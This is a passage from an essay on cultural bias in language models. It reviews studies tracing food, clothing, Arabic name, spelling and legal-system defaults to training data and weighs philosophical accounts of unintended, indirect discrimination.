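The trained models had shifted towards the most common answers. Real respondents gave the most popular answer 50% of the time, and the trained models gave it more often. This makes sense if the goal is to agree with as many people as possible. When 39% of people choose one answer to a question about attending religious services, a model that always gives that answer agrees with 39% of people, more than it would by always giving any other answer. But it never gives the answers chosen by the other 61%. Training a model to represent a country better could therefore make it less likely to give the answers of minorities within that country.

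### Tracing foods and clothes to the training text

Few studies have compared a model's cultural answers with its training text, because few developers publish that text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for OLMo-7B and its pretraining corpus, Dolma. The researchers had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably liked to eat at dinner or was probably wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic. A second model then picked out the foods and garments, which the study calls symbols, yielding 2,370 different food symbols and 1,002 clothing symbols.

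Nearly all of the 110 cultures in the study are countries, so the Meitei count as Indian. Because the prompts name the culture, the study examines the second part of the mixture, which is what the model produces for a given culture.

Li and colleagues wanted to know which symbols the model had "memorised", meaning that it had learned from the corpus that this food or garment went with this culture. They decided this in three steps:

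1. **Find documents that link the two.** A document counts if it mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the culture and the symbol appear within 2,048 tokens of each other. It also counts if the culture has at least half as many mentions as the others combined, but then the two must be within two sentences of each other.
2. **Score the link.** The score is the share of all documents mentioning the symbol that link it to this culture.
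3. **Look for outliers.** The researchers compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had produced the symbol. If one culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the symbol counted as memorised for that culture. When five or fewer cultures were involved, the highest scorer won, provided its score was above a minimum.

The third step can never classify a symbol produced for six or seven cultures as memorised, because no number in a set that small can be 2.6 standard deviations above the set's average.

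People born in eight of the countries and now living in the United States judged whether symbols were typical of their culture. Their judgements matched the method's labels fairly well, with a score of 0.85 out of 1 for clothing and 0.67 for food. In one disagreement, the method marked "western style bridal gown" as memorised for India because documents about India mention such gowns, though they are hardly typical of Indian culture.

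By this method, 46% of the different food symbols and 26% of the clothing symbols were memorised. Those figures make the model look better informed than it was, because they count each symbol once no matter how often it appeared. Memorised symbols made up only about 4% of the actual answers about food and under 1% of those about clothing. The rest were mostly of three other kinds:

| Kind of association | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
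|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised: the corpus ties the symbol to this culture | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse: the model produces the symbol for at least half of all cultures | Chicken, rice, jeans, T-shirts | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture: the symbol is memorised for another culture | A kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak: a vaguer version of a memorised symbol | "Robe" instead of kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |

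Averages don't show how widely countries differ. Memorised symbols made up about 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised symbols.

The cross-culture answers aren't always mistakes. The method classed biryani as memorised for India, so when the model gave Pakistani neighbours biryani for dinner, it counted the dish as borrowed, although Pakistanis also eat plenty of biryani. When several peoples share a dish, the method tends to credit the one that appears with it most often in the corpus. It could likewise credit a minority's dish to a larger neighbour that shares it.

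Li and colleagues then compared these patterns with counts from the corpus. The correlations below are between rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared rankings | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioning a culture, and its number of memorised symbols | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| How far a diffuse symbol outnumbers memorised ones in the corpus, and the number of cultures it is produced for | 0.52 | 0.55 |
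| A culture's documents on the topic, and how often its symbols turn up for other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A culture's documents on the topic, and the share of its own answers that contain other cultures' symbols | −0.52 | −0.10 |
| A culture's number of memorised symbols, and the number of vaguer symbols derived from them | −0.03 | 0.17 |

Cultures with more text had more memorised symbols, and their symbols also spread to other cultures. Cultures with less text received more of these borrowed symbols for food, but not for clothing. The vaguer symbols followed no clear pattern.

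Word frequency seems to matter too. Almost all the diffuse clothing symbols were at least a thousand times more common in the corpus than the memorised ones. Although the United States is among the most frequently mentioned countries in Dolma, about 96% of the answers about American clothing contained only diffuse symbols. Jeans and T-shirts were so common that the method did not associate them with any particular culture, which may help explain how a local norm can pass for a universal one.

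Changing the temperature or the number of most likely tokens the model could choose from made little difference to which symbols appeared. A partial repeat on ten cultures with a newer version of the model gave similar correlations. No one has run a comparable test of the method on models from other developers.

### Western names in Arabic sentences

Choosing a language is another way to suggest a culture without naming it, but it doesn't always work. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a test called CAMeL from 628 Arabic prompts based on social media posts and 20,368 names of people, foods, drinks, places and other things. Each name is associated with either Arab or Western culture. In 250 of the prompts, the context suits only an Arab answer. In one of these, someone proud of their Arab cooking is about to name the dish they made that day.

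The researchers filled the gap in each sentence with Arab and Western names and recorded which the model gave a higher probability. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western name was more likely, so it should be close to zero for the Arab prompts. Averages for the 16 models were mostly between 40% and 60%, about the same as on prompts with no cultural clue, so the Arab context made almost no difference. The scores don't show a strong preference for Western names, since random guessing would give 50%.

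Models trained only on Arabic text also did poorly, although most of the multilingual models did worse. Adding a label that meant "Arab" to the prompt barely helped, and adding a few examples of Arab names lowered most models' scores. All these models are several generations old, so their scores don't measure how current systems perform.

To see whether the training text was partly responsible, Naous and colleagues gave the same test to simple word-counting models built from six collections of Arabic text. These models reflect little more than how often words occur together. The Arabic Wikipedia model scored the most Western, followed by the models built from international news and web pages. Those built from local news and social media posts scored the least Western.

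The researchers think this happens because much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects. They also suspect that many Arabic web pages are machine translations from languages such as English. A developer could therefore double the Arabic text in a corpus while adding very little about Arab life. The usual preference for "high-quality" text could make the problem worse, since Wikipedia is a standard example of such text. The same problem could affect a minority language whose web pages are mostly translations.

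Prompting a model in a local language doesn't reliably bring out the local culture either. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, found that prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali produced stories less similar to traditional ones than English prompts did. Part of this difference may be because the study compared the stories with English translations of the traditional ones.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), a follow-up to CAMeL, found that rarity was only part of the explanation. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 names of things such as foods and places in both Arabic and English. They put samples of up to 1,000 Arab and 1,000 Western names of each type into matching sentences in the two languages and asked models to pick out the name. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 identified 96% of Western places and 81% of Arab ones, while in English it identified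 nearly all of both. Much of the gap therefore came from the language of the test.

As expected, the models did badly on Arab names that were very rare in Arabic web text, but they also did badly on names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these frequent names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, a dish of rice and meat, also means "flipped", and the name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Western names rarely have this problem because in Arabic they are usually transcriptions of foreign sounds.

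Tokenisation can also make the names of dishes harder to recognise. When an Arabic word that means "flipped" is also the name of a dish, and the word is a single token, the two meanings may be indistinguishable to the model until it uses the surrounding words. Naous and Xu found that models were least accurate on single-token names, and that on those names, models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse than models with medium-sized ones. More Arabic text alone might not fix this. The finding concerns recognising a name that is already in a sentence, so it only partly explains why a model would suggest a Western dish.

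### What remains unproven

None of these studies added or removed a culture's text and then pretrained the model again, so the link between rarity in pretraining data and a model's answers rests on correlations. Other explanations are possible. Countries that appear often in English text also tend to have more tourists, emigrants and restaurants abroad, so their dishes may have well-known English names that are easier for a model to learn and for researchers to find. Evidence from deliberate changes to training is much stronger for post-training than for pretraining.

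There is also no formula for predicting a group's share of a model's output from its share of the training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the science of AI training, that researchers mostly describe bias in finished models and can't yet predict it from the data. Their example is an image generator meant to show the real proportion of women in a profession. Matching that proportion in the training images is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result.

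If so, the 97% and 3% in the wedding example can illustrate how a default grows, but they can't be used to predict a real model's answers. The order of the data also matters. Biderman and colleagues note that text used late in training has more influence, so the same thousand pages about Meitei weddings might have a different effect at the end than at the beginning. They list the erasure of cultures as an open problem and call for experiments that connect training choices to what models produce.

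Outsiders cannot count the documents in a closed model's training data, so Naous and Xu had to use a public web corpus as a stand-in for the training data of the models they tested. Researchers can still ask a closed model the same open question a thousand times and record its default answer. Some companies also let customers train a copy further, as Dierking and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 mini. But only the company has the records needed to trace that answer to a particular stage of training.

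## When a local norm passes for universal

Asking a model the same open question a thousand times shows which culture it defaults to, but it takes a separate test to show whether its answers present that culture's habits as universal.

### A test for apparent universality

A model encodes a culture as universal, in the sense used here, if its answers do three things:

1. **They supply one culture's norm.** The request leaves the culture open, and most of the answers follow the same culture.
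2. **They leave out the label.** Nothing in the answer says whose norm it is.
3. **They label the alternatives.** When the request names another culture, the answer treats that culture's norm as a special case, for instance by calling it "traditional" or explaining it to an outsider. It does this less when the request names the default culture.

A researcher could test whether a model treats a local norm as universal by making three requests: "Describe a wedding", "Describe an American wedding" and "Describe a Meitei wedding". The model fails if it answers the first request by describing an American wedding without saying it is American, and explains customs only for the Meitei wedding.

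Some answers don't belong to any one culture, such as a description of two people making promises in front of their families. A fair test has to allow for them. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models judge GPT-4o's English answers to 100 everyday questions, with "no cultural bias" as a possible verdict. The strictest judge found 10% of the answers neutral and the most lenient found 99%, so a neutrality score from a single AI judge means very little.

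Knowing more about one culture than another is a different problem from treating one culture's norms as universal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A model that knows so little about Ethiopia could still ask which country a user has in mind, and a model that answers every question about Ethiopia correctly could still describe an American wedding whenever the user doesn't name a country.

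### Marked and unmarked norms

The third part of the test comes from linguistics. "Lion" can mean any member of the species, while "lioness" means only a female. Linguists call "lioness" the marked form, because it has an extra ending and a narrower meaning, and "lion" the unmarked form. Sociologists have extended the idea to people. Someone who calls a woman "a nurse" but a man "a male nurse" is treating women as the normal case. In the same way, calling one ceremony a "wedding" and another a "Meitei wedding" marks the second as the exception. In Imphal, the capital of Manipur, a Meitei speaker would have no reason to add "Meitei".

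Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, turned markedness into a number. Commercial image generators often have a language model rewrite the user's request before they draw anything. The researchers gave three such systems 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", first in English with no country and then with a country named, in a language of that country. They converted each rewritten request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculated

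markedness = 1 − cos(plain version, version with a country)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a score near 0 means that naming the country changed almost nothing. The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, which means that when the country was not named, the living room was closest to an American one. The United Kingdom had the next lowest score.

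Finland had the highest score, 0.47, though its culture is not especially marginal. Language may explain part of this, since the plain and American requests were in English and the Finnish ones weren't. Urman and colleagues also stress that a high score isn't a fault in itself, because a request for a Finnish living room should produce something Finnish. The concern is that some countries need much less marking than others.

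### Young on cultural imperialism

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described a similar pattern in human societies. In her essay *Five Faces of Oppression*, first published in 1988, Young (2014) argues that oppression can arise without a tyrant, from "unquestioned norms, habits, and symbols" and the combined effects of people following ordinary rules. She divides it into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

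In her 1990 book, Young writes that cultural imperialism makes a dominant group's experience and culture universal through its "establishment as the norm" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide). She writes that society makes everyone else's perspective invisible while also stereotyping them and marking them out as "the Other" (quoted in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare).

A group can be both invisible and conspicuous, and the test above separates the two. The Meitei are invisible when someone asks for a wedding, but conspicuous if the request specifies a Meitei wedding.

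Young also explains why members of a dominant group rarely notice that their norms are local. In her example, an American Indian group thought of itself simply as "the people" until it met other groups and came to see itself as one among several. Presumably members of every culture start out unaware that their norms are particular to them. Under cultural imperialism, one group's norms become the standard for everybody else.

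Her account concerns whole societies, where the dominant group's norms also govern schools, courts and workplaces. By that standard, a chatbot's description of a white wedding isn't oppression by itself, though it could add to an existing pattern.

### Who gets the word "traditional"

Language models mark some cultures more than others. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had three models complete sentences about a neighbour's dinner, clothes, music and five other topics, using the same kind of prompts as the tracing study of OLMo-7B. They collected 100 completions per topic for each of 110 countries and regions and counted two kinds of marker: the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine", and an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". An answer such as "couscous and Merguez sausages" had neither.

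The models mostly used "traditional" for countries in Asia, Eastern Europe and the group the study calls African-Islamic. GPT-4 used the word in nearly every answer about clothing for countries in several of these regions. Mistral 7B used it least for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries, so the split was not simply between Western and non-Western countries.

When the team also tried leaving out the nationality, GPT-4 and Mistral produced items that overlapped most with their own answers for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. Together, the two results fit Young's description well, because the cultures that the models marked least were largely the ones they supplied when nobody named a culture.

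However, an explanation in brackets can be considerate, since most people who read English have probably never eaten harira, and the rest can read past it in a moment. The same explanation would be odd in an answer to an Algerian, but the model had no information about who was reading. The count also treats "Algerian food" as marked even without the word "traditional". All three models are long out of date. The study also used only English and treated each country as one culture, so it can't show whether the models mark Kabyle food more than other Algerian food.

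Newer evidence on defaults is mixed. *Metaphors We Compute By*, a 2026 test of figurative language, compared metaphors that models wrote for no particular culture with those they wrote for named cultures. For death, the unlabelled metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For success, they were sometimes closer to another culture's than to the American ones, and for freedom the result varied with the comparison. *Metaphors We Compute By* concludes that the default doesn't consistently favour one culture. A model that shows no bias on one subject can therefore still show it on another.

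### American English as plain English

Researchers can trace a default through the whole pipeline using spelling and vocabulary, because variants such as "color" and "colour" mean the same thing. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and looked for them at each stage.

In six pretraining corpora, American spellings made up between 73% and 87% of the matches, and American vocabulary between 61% and 75%. Wikipedia was the most balanced and a collection of books the least. Another 21 public post-training datasets contained 28.9 million matches, of which 76.17% were American, and American forms were the majority in every dataset. The share was highest, at 86.86%, in the safety-preference data, which is used to train models to recognize the safer of two answers.

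The study uses an even split between American and British English as its baseline. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so counting only those two countries would justify a larger American share. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other places also follow largely British conventions. Nobody has worked out what split would match the world's writers of English.

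The next stage is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. For GPT-4o, an American spelling from the list took 2.65 tokens on average and its British counterpart 2.77. British spellings often have an extra letter, which may account for some of this gap. The gap was wider for vocabulary, at 2.21 tokens for American words and 2.57 for British ones. The tokeniser of StableLM 2, a model from a British company, split every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's did. A developer outside the United States can therefore pass on an American convention by reusing an American component.

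Nayeem and Rafiei also tested which form the models themselves expect. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the American or British form and compared the average loss per token, the measure of surprise that pretraining reduces:

gap = loss(British version) − loss(American version)

To keep the tokeniser from affecting the result, the researchers used only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. The gap was positive in all ten models they tested, the base and post-trained versions of five model families, and it was larger after post-training in every family. The increase fits the lean in the post-training data but doesn't prove that the data caused it, since the researchers didn't retrain any models.

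Finally, ten models answered general-knowledge questions in about 50 words. The researchers had removed every question that contained a word from their list, and a program then classified each answer as American or British. When the instruction said only "English", between 66% and 79% of the answers came out as American. When it asked for British English, the results varied widely:

| Model | Formal questions: English | Formal questions: British English | Informal questions: English | Informal questions: British English |
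|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Falcon3 7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The three smallest models, including the last two in the table, barely changed their answers in response to the request. The larger models changed theirs a great deal, but the program still classed many of their answers as American.

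Some of that remainder is probably measurement error. The program has no neutral category, and a 50-word answer about photosynthesis may contain nothing distinctively British or American. In a trial on news articles, it misclassified about one in ten BBC passages as American. That error rate is too low to explain 30% or 45%, though it could be higher for short answers. Developers have since replaced all the larger models in the table, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

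British English is not a minority culture in the ordinary sense, and a British reader who sees "color" loses very little. The study is useful here because its pairs of British and American terms differ in form but not in content. There is no equivalent list for Meitei weddings, where a change of culture changes the content as well as the words. The study's findings meet the first two parts of the test, since the models used American forms without labeling them as American, but the study didn't examine how models describe other varieties of English.

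### Whose law a chatbot assumes

A wrong default does more harm when the question is about tax or unemployment benefit. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) cite a report in a Canadian business publication that accountants were correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. To see how often models assume a country, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every clue to the location.

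Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, received each prompt in English and Mandarin in three ways: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's system each response described, without seeing which model had written it. A second person checked 150 of the responses and agreed with the annotator on 83%.

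The table gives percentages of responses for two of the three conditions. The instruction to be helpful barely changed how often the models settled on one country.

| Instruction | Developers | Prompt language | United States | China | Another single place | Several places | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
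| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

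The language of the prompt affected the answers more than the developer's home country did. All seven models were more likely to describe China's system when prompted in Chinese and the American system when prompted in English. When required to give a single answer, they gave American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Tan and colleagues found something similar for food, festivals and manners. Prompting in Chinese moved the models' default towards East Asia but didn't remove it.

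The culture a model treats as universal may vary with the language of the question. If two neighbours in Toronto ask about parental leave, the model could give the one who asks in Chinese the rules of a country she left years ago, and the one who asks in English the rules of a country he has never lived in.

When the models didn't have to give a single answer, however, most of their English responses avoided assuming a country by comparing several or keeping to general principles. The audit also counts a response as American whether it opens with "In the United States" or simply calls the tax authority the IRS. Only the second kind presents a local rule as a general one, and the figures don't separate the two.

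Country labels also cannot show what happens to minorities within a country. In India, for example, the law on marriage and inheritance depends partly on religion. An answer that applied Hindu marriage law to a Muslim couple would still count as correct for India.

### Concepts a system has no place for

A default can also be built into a system's design and affect what the system can represent. This problem is called language modelling bias. The technology's design makes it handle some languages less accurately than others, so speakers of those languages have to simplify what they say to fit the favoured language.

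Family words are one example. Hungarian has common words for "elder brother" and "younger brother" but none for just "brother". Machine translators have turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence meaning that the speaker's *elder* brother is three years younger. The same thing happened in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. In parts of South India, there are as many as 16 words for a cousin, depending on things like age, gender and side of the family, and using the right one is basic politeness.

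Some systems translate between two other languages by going through English. French and Italian both have separate words for male and female cousins, but English doesn't, so the French *cousine* (a female cousin) can become "cousin" in English and then *cugino* (a male cousin) in Italian. Multilingual dictionary databases often have a similar flaw, because their builders started with a list of English word meanings and attached other languages to it. Swahili and Japanese each have different words for raw and cooked rice, and a database that files them all under the English "rice" loses that distinction.

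More Swahili text wouldn't repair such a database, so the researchers who named the problem distinguish it from a shortage of data. Their description fits chatbots less well, because a language model has no fixed list of concepts and can explain all 16 kinds of cousin in English if asked. Its architecture and its way of splitting words into tokens can still suit some languages better than others, but this makes a concept harder to learn, not impossible.

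The same researchers call the result an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers, such as giving their word too little credit. One type, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people are at a disadvantage because the concepts others share don't cover their experience. On this view, a Tamil speaker who has to call sixteen relatives "cousin" is wronged, not just inconvenienced, because people who don't speak her language decided without her that her way of understanding a family wasn't knowledge the system needed.

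Mistranslating "cousin" once is just an error, and the Tamil speaker herself has all the words she needs. Such errors are easier to call an injustice when they repeatedly affect the same communities and those communities have no say in the system's design.

### Is the commonest default the most useful?

One could object that a system has to assume something, and that the most common norm will be right most often. An answer that covered every kind of wedding would be too long to read, and a chatbot that asked about religion and region before suggesting a dinner would soon lose its users.

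This is a good argument for spelling. Every English text has to use one spelling or another, readers can see immediately which one it uses, and the wrong one does little harm. But the argument doesn't excuse a model that keeps writing American English after the user has asked for British, because no assumption is needed at that point.

The most common custom in the training data may differ from the most common one among a product's users, and both may differ from the most common one in the world. For example, fewer than a quarter of the world's English speakers live in the United States, so American employment law would not apply to most of the people who might ask about employment law in English. A particular chatbot's users could still be mostly American, but only the company would know.

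The cost of a mistake matters as well. Suppose that a share *m* of users fall outside the default, that a wrong answer costs each of them *L*, and that a question about their situation would cost every user a small amount of effort, *k*. A silent default does less harm overall than asking only if

*m* × *L* < *k*

With *m* at 3%, using the default is better than asking if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a question, since 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, which is less than 1. If a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad, asking is better, since 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is more than 1. An unsuitable dinner suggestion probably fits the first case. A missed deadline at an employment tribunal, which Wang and Suresh mention as a known result of chatbots using another country's law, clearly fits the second. Leaving out a label such as "in the United States" makes *L* larger, because users can't correct a mistake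 they don't notice. Adding the label is an alternative to asking and takes almost no effort.

The inequality adds up harm without regard to who bears it. A Meitei user is in the 3% when she asks about weddings, and probably again when she asks about funerals, school holidays and what to cook for guests. If the 3% were different people each time, everyone would get slightly worse service now and then.

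## Whether structural discrimination requires intent

A Meitei user who keeps getting worse answers than her neighbours is at a disadvantage, though probably nobody who built the chatbot had any opinion about the Meitei. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be discrimination, partly over facts, such as how much she is harmed by the omission of her culture from the training data, and partly over what "discrimination" means.

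### An argument in five premises

The case for discrimination without intent runs as follows:

1. Discrimination is disadvantage because of a trait.
2. "Because of" can refer to a cause, which need not be anyone's motive.
3. Omitting a culture from training data disadvantages its members.
4. This disadvantage follows from past or continuing injustice.
5. The cost of repair is too low to justify leaving the omission in place.

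Therefore, the omission can be discrimination even if nobody intended it.

The definition in the first premise comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026). It is morally neutral, so a person can discriminate in this sense without doing anything wrong. The first three premises are enough for the conclusion. The premises about injustice and cost keep the argument from covering every gap in every dataset and connect it with wrongdoing.

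A person can be disadvantaged in one respect even if they are better off overall. If a man fires a woman because she is a woman, he has disadvantaged her with respect to that job, even if she soon finds a better one. Likewise, a chatbot's useless answer about a wedding can disadvantage a user whom it helps in many other ways.

The third premise still needs evidence, but the philosophical dispute starts once both sides grant it.

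### Motive and cause

Suppose an employer fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches (178 cm) and is thinking only about height. Because women are shorter than men on average, they are more likely than men to lose their jobs under this rule.

An employer rejects a woman because she doesn't meet his height requirement. On the motivational reading of "because of", he has discriminated against her as a woman only if her sex was among his reasons. It wasn't, so he has discriminated only against short people. On the explanatory reading, he has discriminated against her as a woman if her sex helps explain why she lost the job. It does, since a man in her place would more likely have been tall enough. This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule disadvantages people who share a trait that the rule doesn't mention.

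In *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, Thomsen (2015) describes a similar case. A factory's new owner installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can use. If men average 180 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, about 24% of the men and 92% of the women are too short. In a workforce with equal numbers of each, roughly 79% of those who lose their jobs are women. Just as a few tall women keep their jobs, a Meitei author who writes like an encyclopedia will probably pass a quality filter.

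Neither reading requires malice. On the motivational reading, the trait need not be the main reason for the decision, and the employer may even think highly of women. Moreau, in *The Moral Seriousness of Indirect Discrimination* (2018), describes a club that sets separate opening hours for Black and Latino visitors to reduce racial tension. Despite the club's good intentions, this is direct discrimination because the rule sorts people by race. The dispute is therefore about whether someone must have the group in mind, which is a much weaker condition than wanting to harm it.

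Unconscious bias is a problem for the motivational reading. An employer may sincerely reject sexism and still respond less favorably to women's applications. Some philosophers reply that a thought can motivate people without their noticing it. Others prefer the explanatory reading because of such cases.

The explanatory reading has difficulties too. The usual test is whether the person would have escaped the disadvantage without the trait, but someone has to decide what else would change with it. The philosopher Lily Hu has raised this problem about sexual harassment, and it also arises for culture. Suppose a Meitei woman asks a chatbot to plan her wedding and it puts the events in the wrong order. An American would probably have received a better plan for an American wedding, but would have received the same flawed plan for a Meitei one. Whether the woman got a bad answer because of her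 culture depends on whether wanting a Meitei wedding is part of being Meitei. It plausibly is, but the test can't establish that.

Moreau compares two Canadian rules that help classify the filters used on training data. The Quebec Soccer Federation banned turbans on the field, which singled out Sikhs. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police required every officer to wear a Stetson hat with the dress uniform, which kept Sikhs out without mentioning them. A filter that deleted Meitei text by name would resemble the turban ban. A "keep only English" filter resembles the Stetson rule because it sets one requirement for every document. A filter that scores prose style is even less explicit about whom it excludes.

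### Eidelson's objections

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar at Harvard, defends a version of the narrower reading. *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Cossette-Lefebvre, 2020) quotes his definition, under which someone discriminates if he treats one person less favourably than he treats or would treat another, and if a difference in how he regards the two with respect to some trait helps explain why. An engineer who has never thought about the Meitei can't meet the second condition.

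Eidelson argues that the wider reading makes far too many things discriminatory. If a state doesn't increase funding for middle schools, pupils from marginalised groups lose the most, and their membership of those groups helps explain the loss. On that reading, the state would be discriminating by leaving its budget alone, which he finds implausible. He also objects that the wider reading misses the central case. People associate discrimination first with hatred and contempt, and a definition that covers height rules equally well makes those attitudes look incidental.

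Training data is especially open to the first objection, because every corpus leaves out most of what people know. A developer who has never paid for a Meitei cookbook has omitted something, and so has a company that makes a model only for mathematics. Premises 4 and 5 exclude many such cases, but they don't fully answer Eidelson. His school budget example might satisfy them too, if the pupils' groups had suffered injustice and the state could easily afford the money. In that case, the two sides differ only in their intuitions about how broadly the word "discrimination" should apply.

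Eidelson's own definition covers more than open prejudice. He discusses Anatole France's joke about laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Legislators probably passed such laws because they gave little weight to the interests of the poor, and Eidelson counts this as direct discrimination in the making of the rule. An AI company would discriminate in the same way if it postponed work on a language because its managers thought the speakers mattered less. The evidence for that motive would be in the company's records of its decisions, since the model's answers could look the same whatever the reason for the delay.

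### Equal treatment with unequal results

Cossette-Lefebvre replies that some cases fall between deliberate discrimination and ordinary inequality. His example, taken from Hellman's discussion of a real company, is a seniority rule. The company had reserved its better jobs for white employees. When the law ended this segregation, the company opened all jobs to everyone but kept its old rule of preferring candidates with the most seniority in the relevant type of job. Black employees had no seniority in the better jobs because the company had kept them out. The rule could have been acceptable to everybody when the company adopted it, so its origin need not show bias. Cossette-Lefebvre thinks calling the result a mere inequality leaves out how it came about.

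The case is a good parallel for a filter that favors text resembling what is already plentiful and respected. The parallel is limited, however, because the company had carried out the segregation itself, while most AI developers did nothing to make a culture's writing scarce.

Thomsen counts a wider range of cases as discrimination than Eidelson does. He defines indirect discrimination as equal treatment that disadvantages people because of their group membership. In one of his examples, a council requires all children to attend a school near home. Black children mostly live near the worse schools, so they get a worse education. When indirect discrimination is wrong, Thomsen thinks harm best explains why. He accepts that our obligations may then be more extensive than people usually assume, whereas Eidelson would see that as a reason to reject the definition.

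Thomsen allows that a group's disadvantage can be a coincidence rather than discrimination. If a factory owner fires half the workers by lottery and all the women happen to lose, their sex played no part in the outcome. By contrast, deleting data at random puts a rare culture at greater risk of disappearing because it is rare, even though the procedure treats every page alike. Suppose a developer deletes half of all web pages at random to save space. If only three pages describe Meitei funerals, the chance of losing all three is (1/2)³, or one in eight. With a thousand pages, the chance of losing them all is practically zero.

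### Injustice carried forward

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that there is a general duty not to make earlier injustices worse. She applies this idea to decisions that rely on data in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). In her account, someone compounds an injustice if they take the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and their action deepens or entrenches the harm.

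One of her examples is an applicant, Aliyah, who went to a poor school because the state distributed money unjustly. An employer rejects Aliyah for lacking skills. The employer didn't cause the injustice, but it used one of the injustice's effects as a reason to reject her and made those effects worse. A filter that favours prose from wealthier schools, as the one tested on high school newspapers did, could do the same to writers whose schools taught less of that style.

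Hellman also distinguishes two ways in which injustice affects data. It can make data inaccurate, as in her example of face recognition systems that work badly for Black people because developers trained them on too few Black faces, if injustice explains the shortage. It can also produce facts that the data records correctly. Suppose a government kept a language out of schools for generations, and its speakers now write little. A web crawl may correctly show few pages in that language, but a developer who allots training text by those counts still carries the injustice forward.

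Hellman's principle against compounding injustice gives only a reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. She thinks it may matter in hiring only when candidates are nearly equal. It also requires some evidence that injustice caused the disadvantage, though a well-founded belief is enough. That evidence is easy to find for African American Language (AAL), given the history of slavery and segregation. But a small language may have few pages simply because it has few speakers, which may be nobody's fault. Hellman leaves open whether people also have a reason not to compound misfortune.

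Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political theorist at Aarhus University, holds that indirect discrimination must be suitably connected with past or present direct discrimination against the same group. Cossette-Lefebvre rejects this condition with an example from the legal scholar Oran Doyle. Laws against anal sex, and laws that recognised only opposite-sex couples, disadvantaged gay men before society thought of them as a group and could single them out for direct discrimination. If indirect discrimination always required this connection, cultures so little known that outsiders have no prejudices about them could be the hardest to count as victims.

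### Negligence and the accommodation of the dominant group

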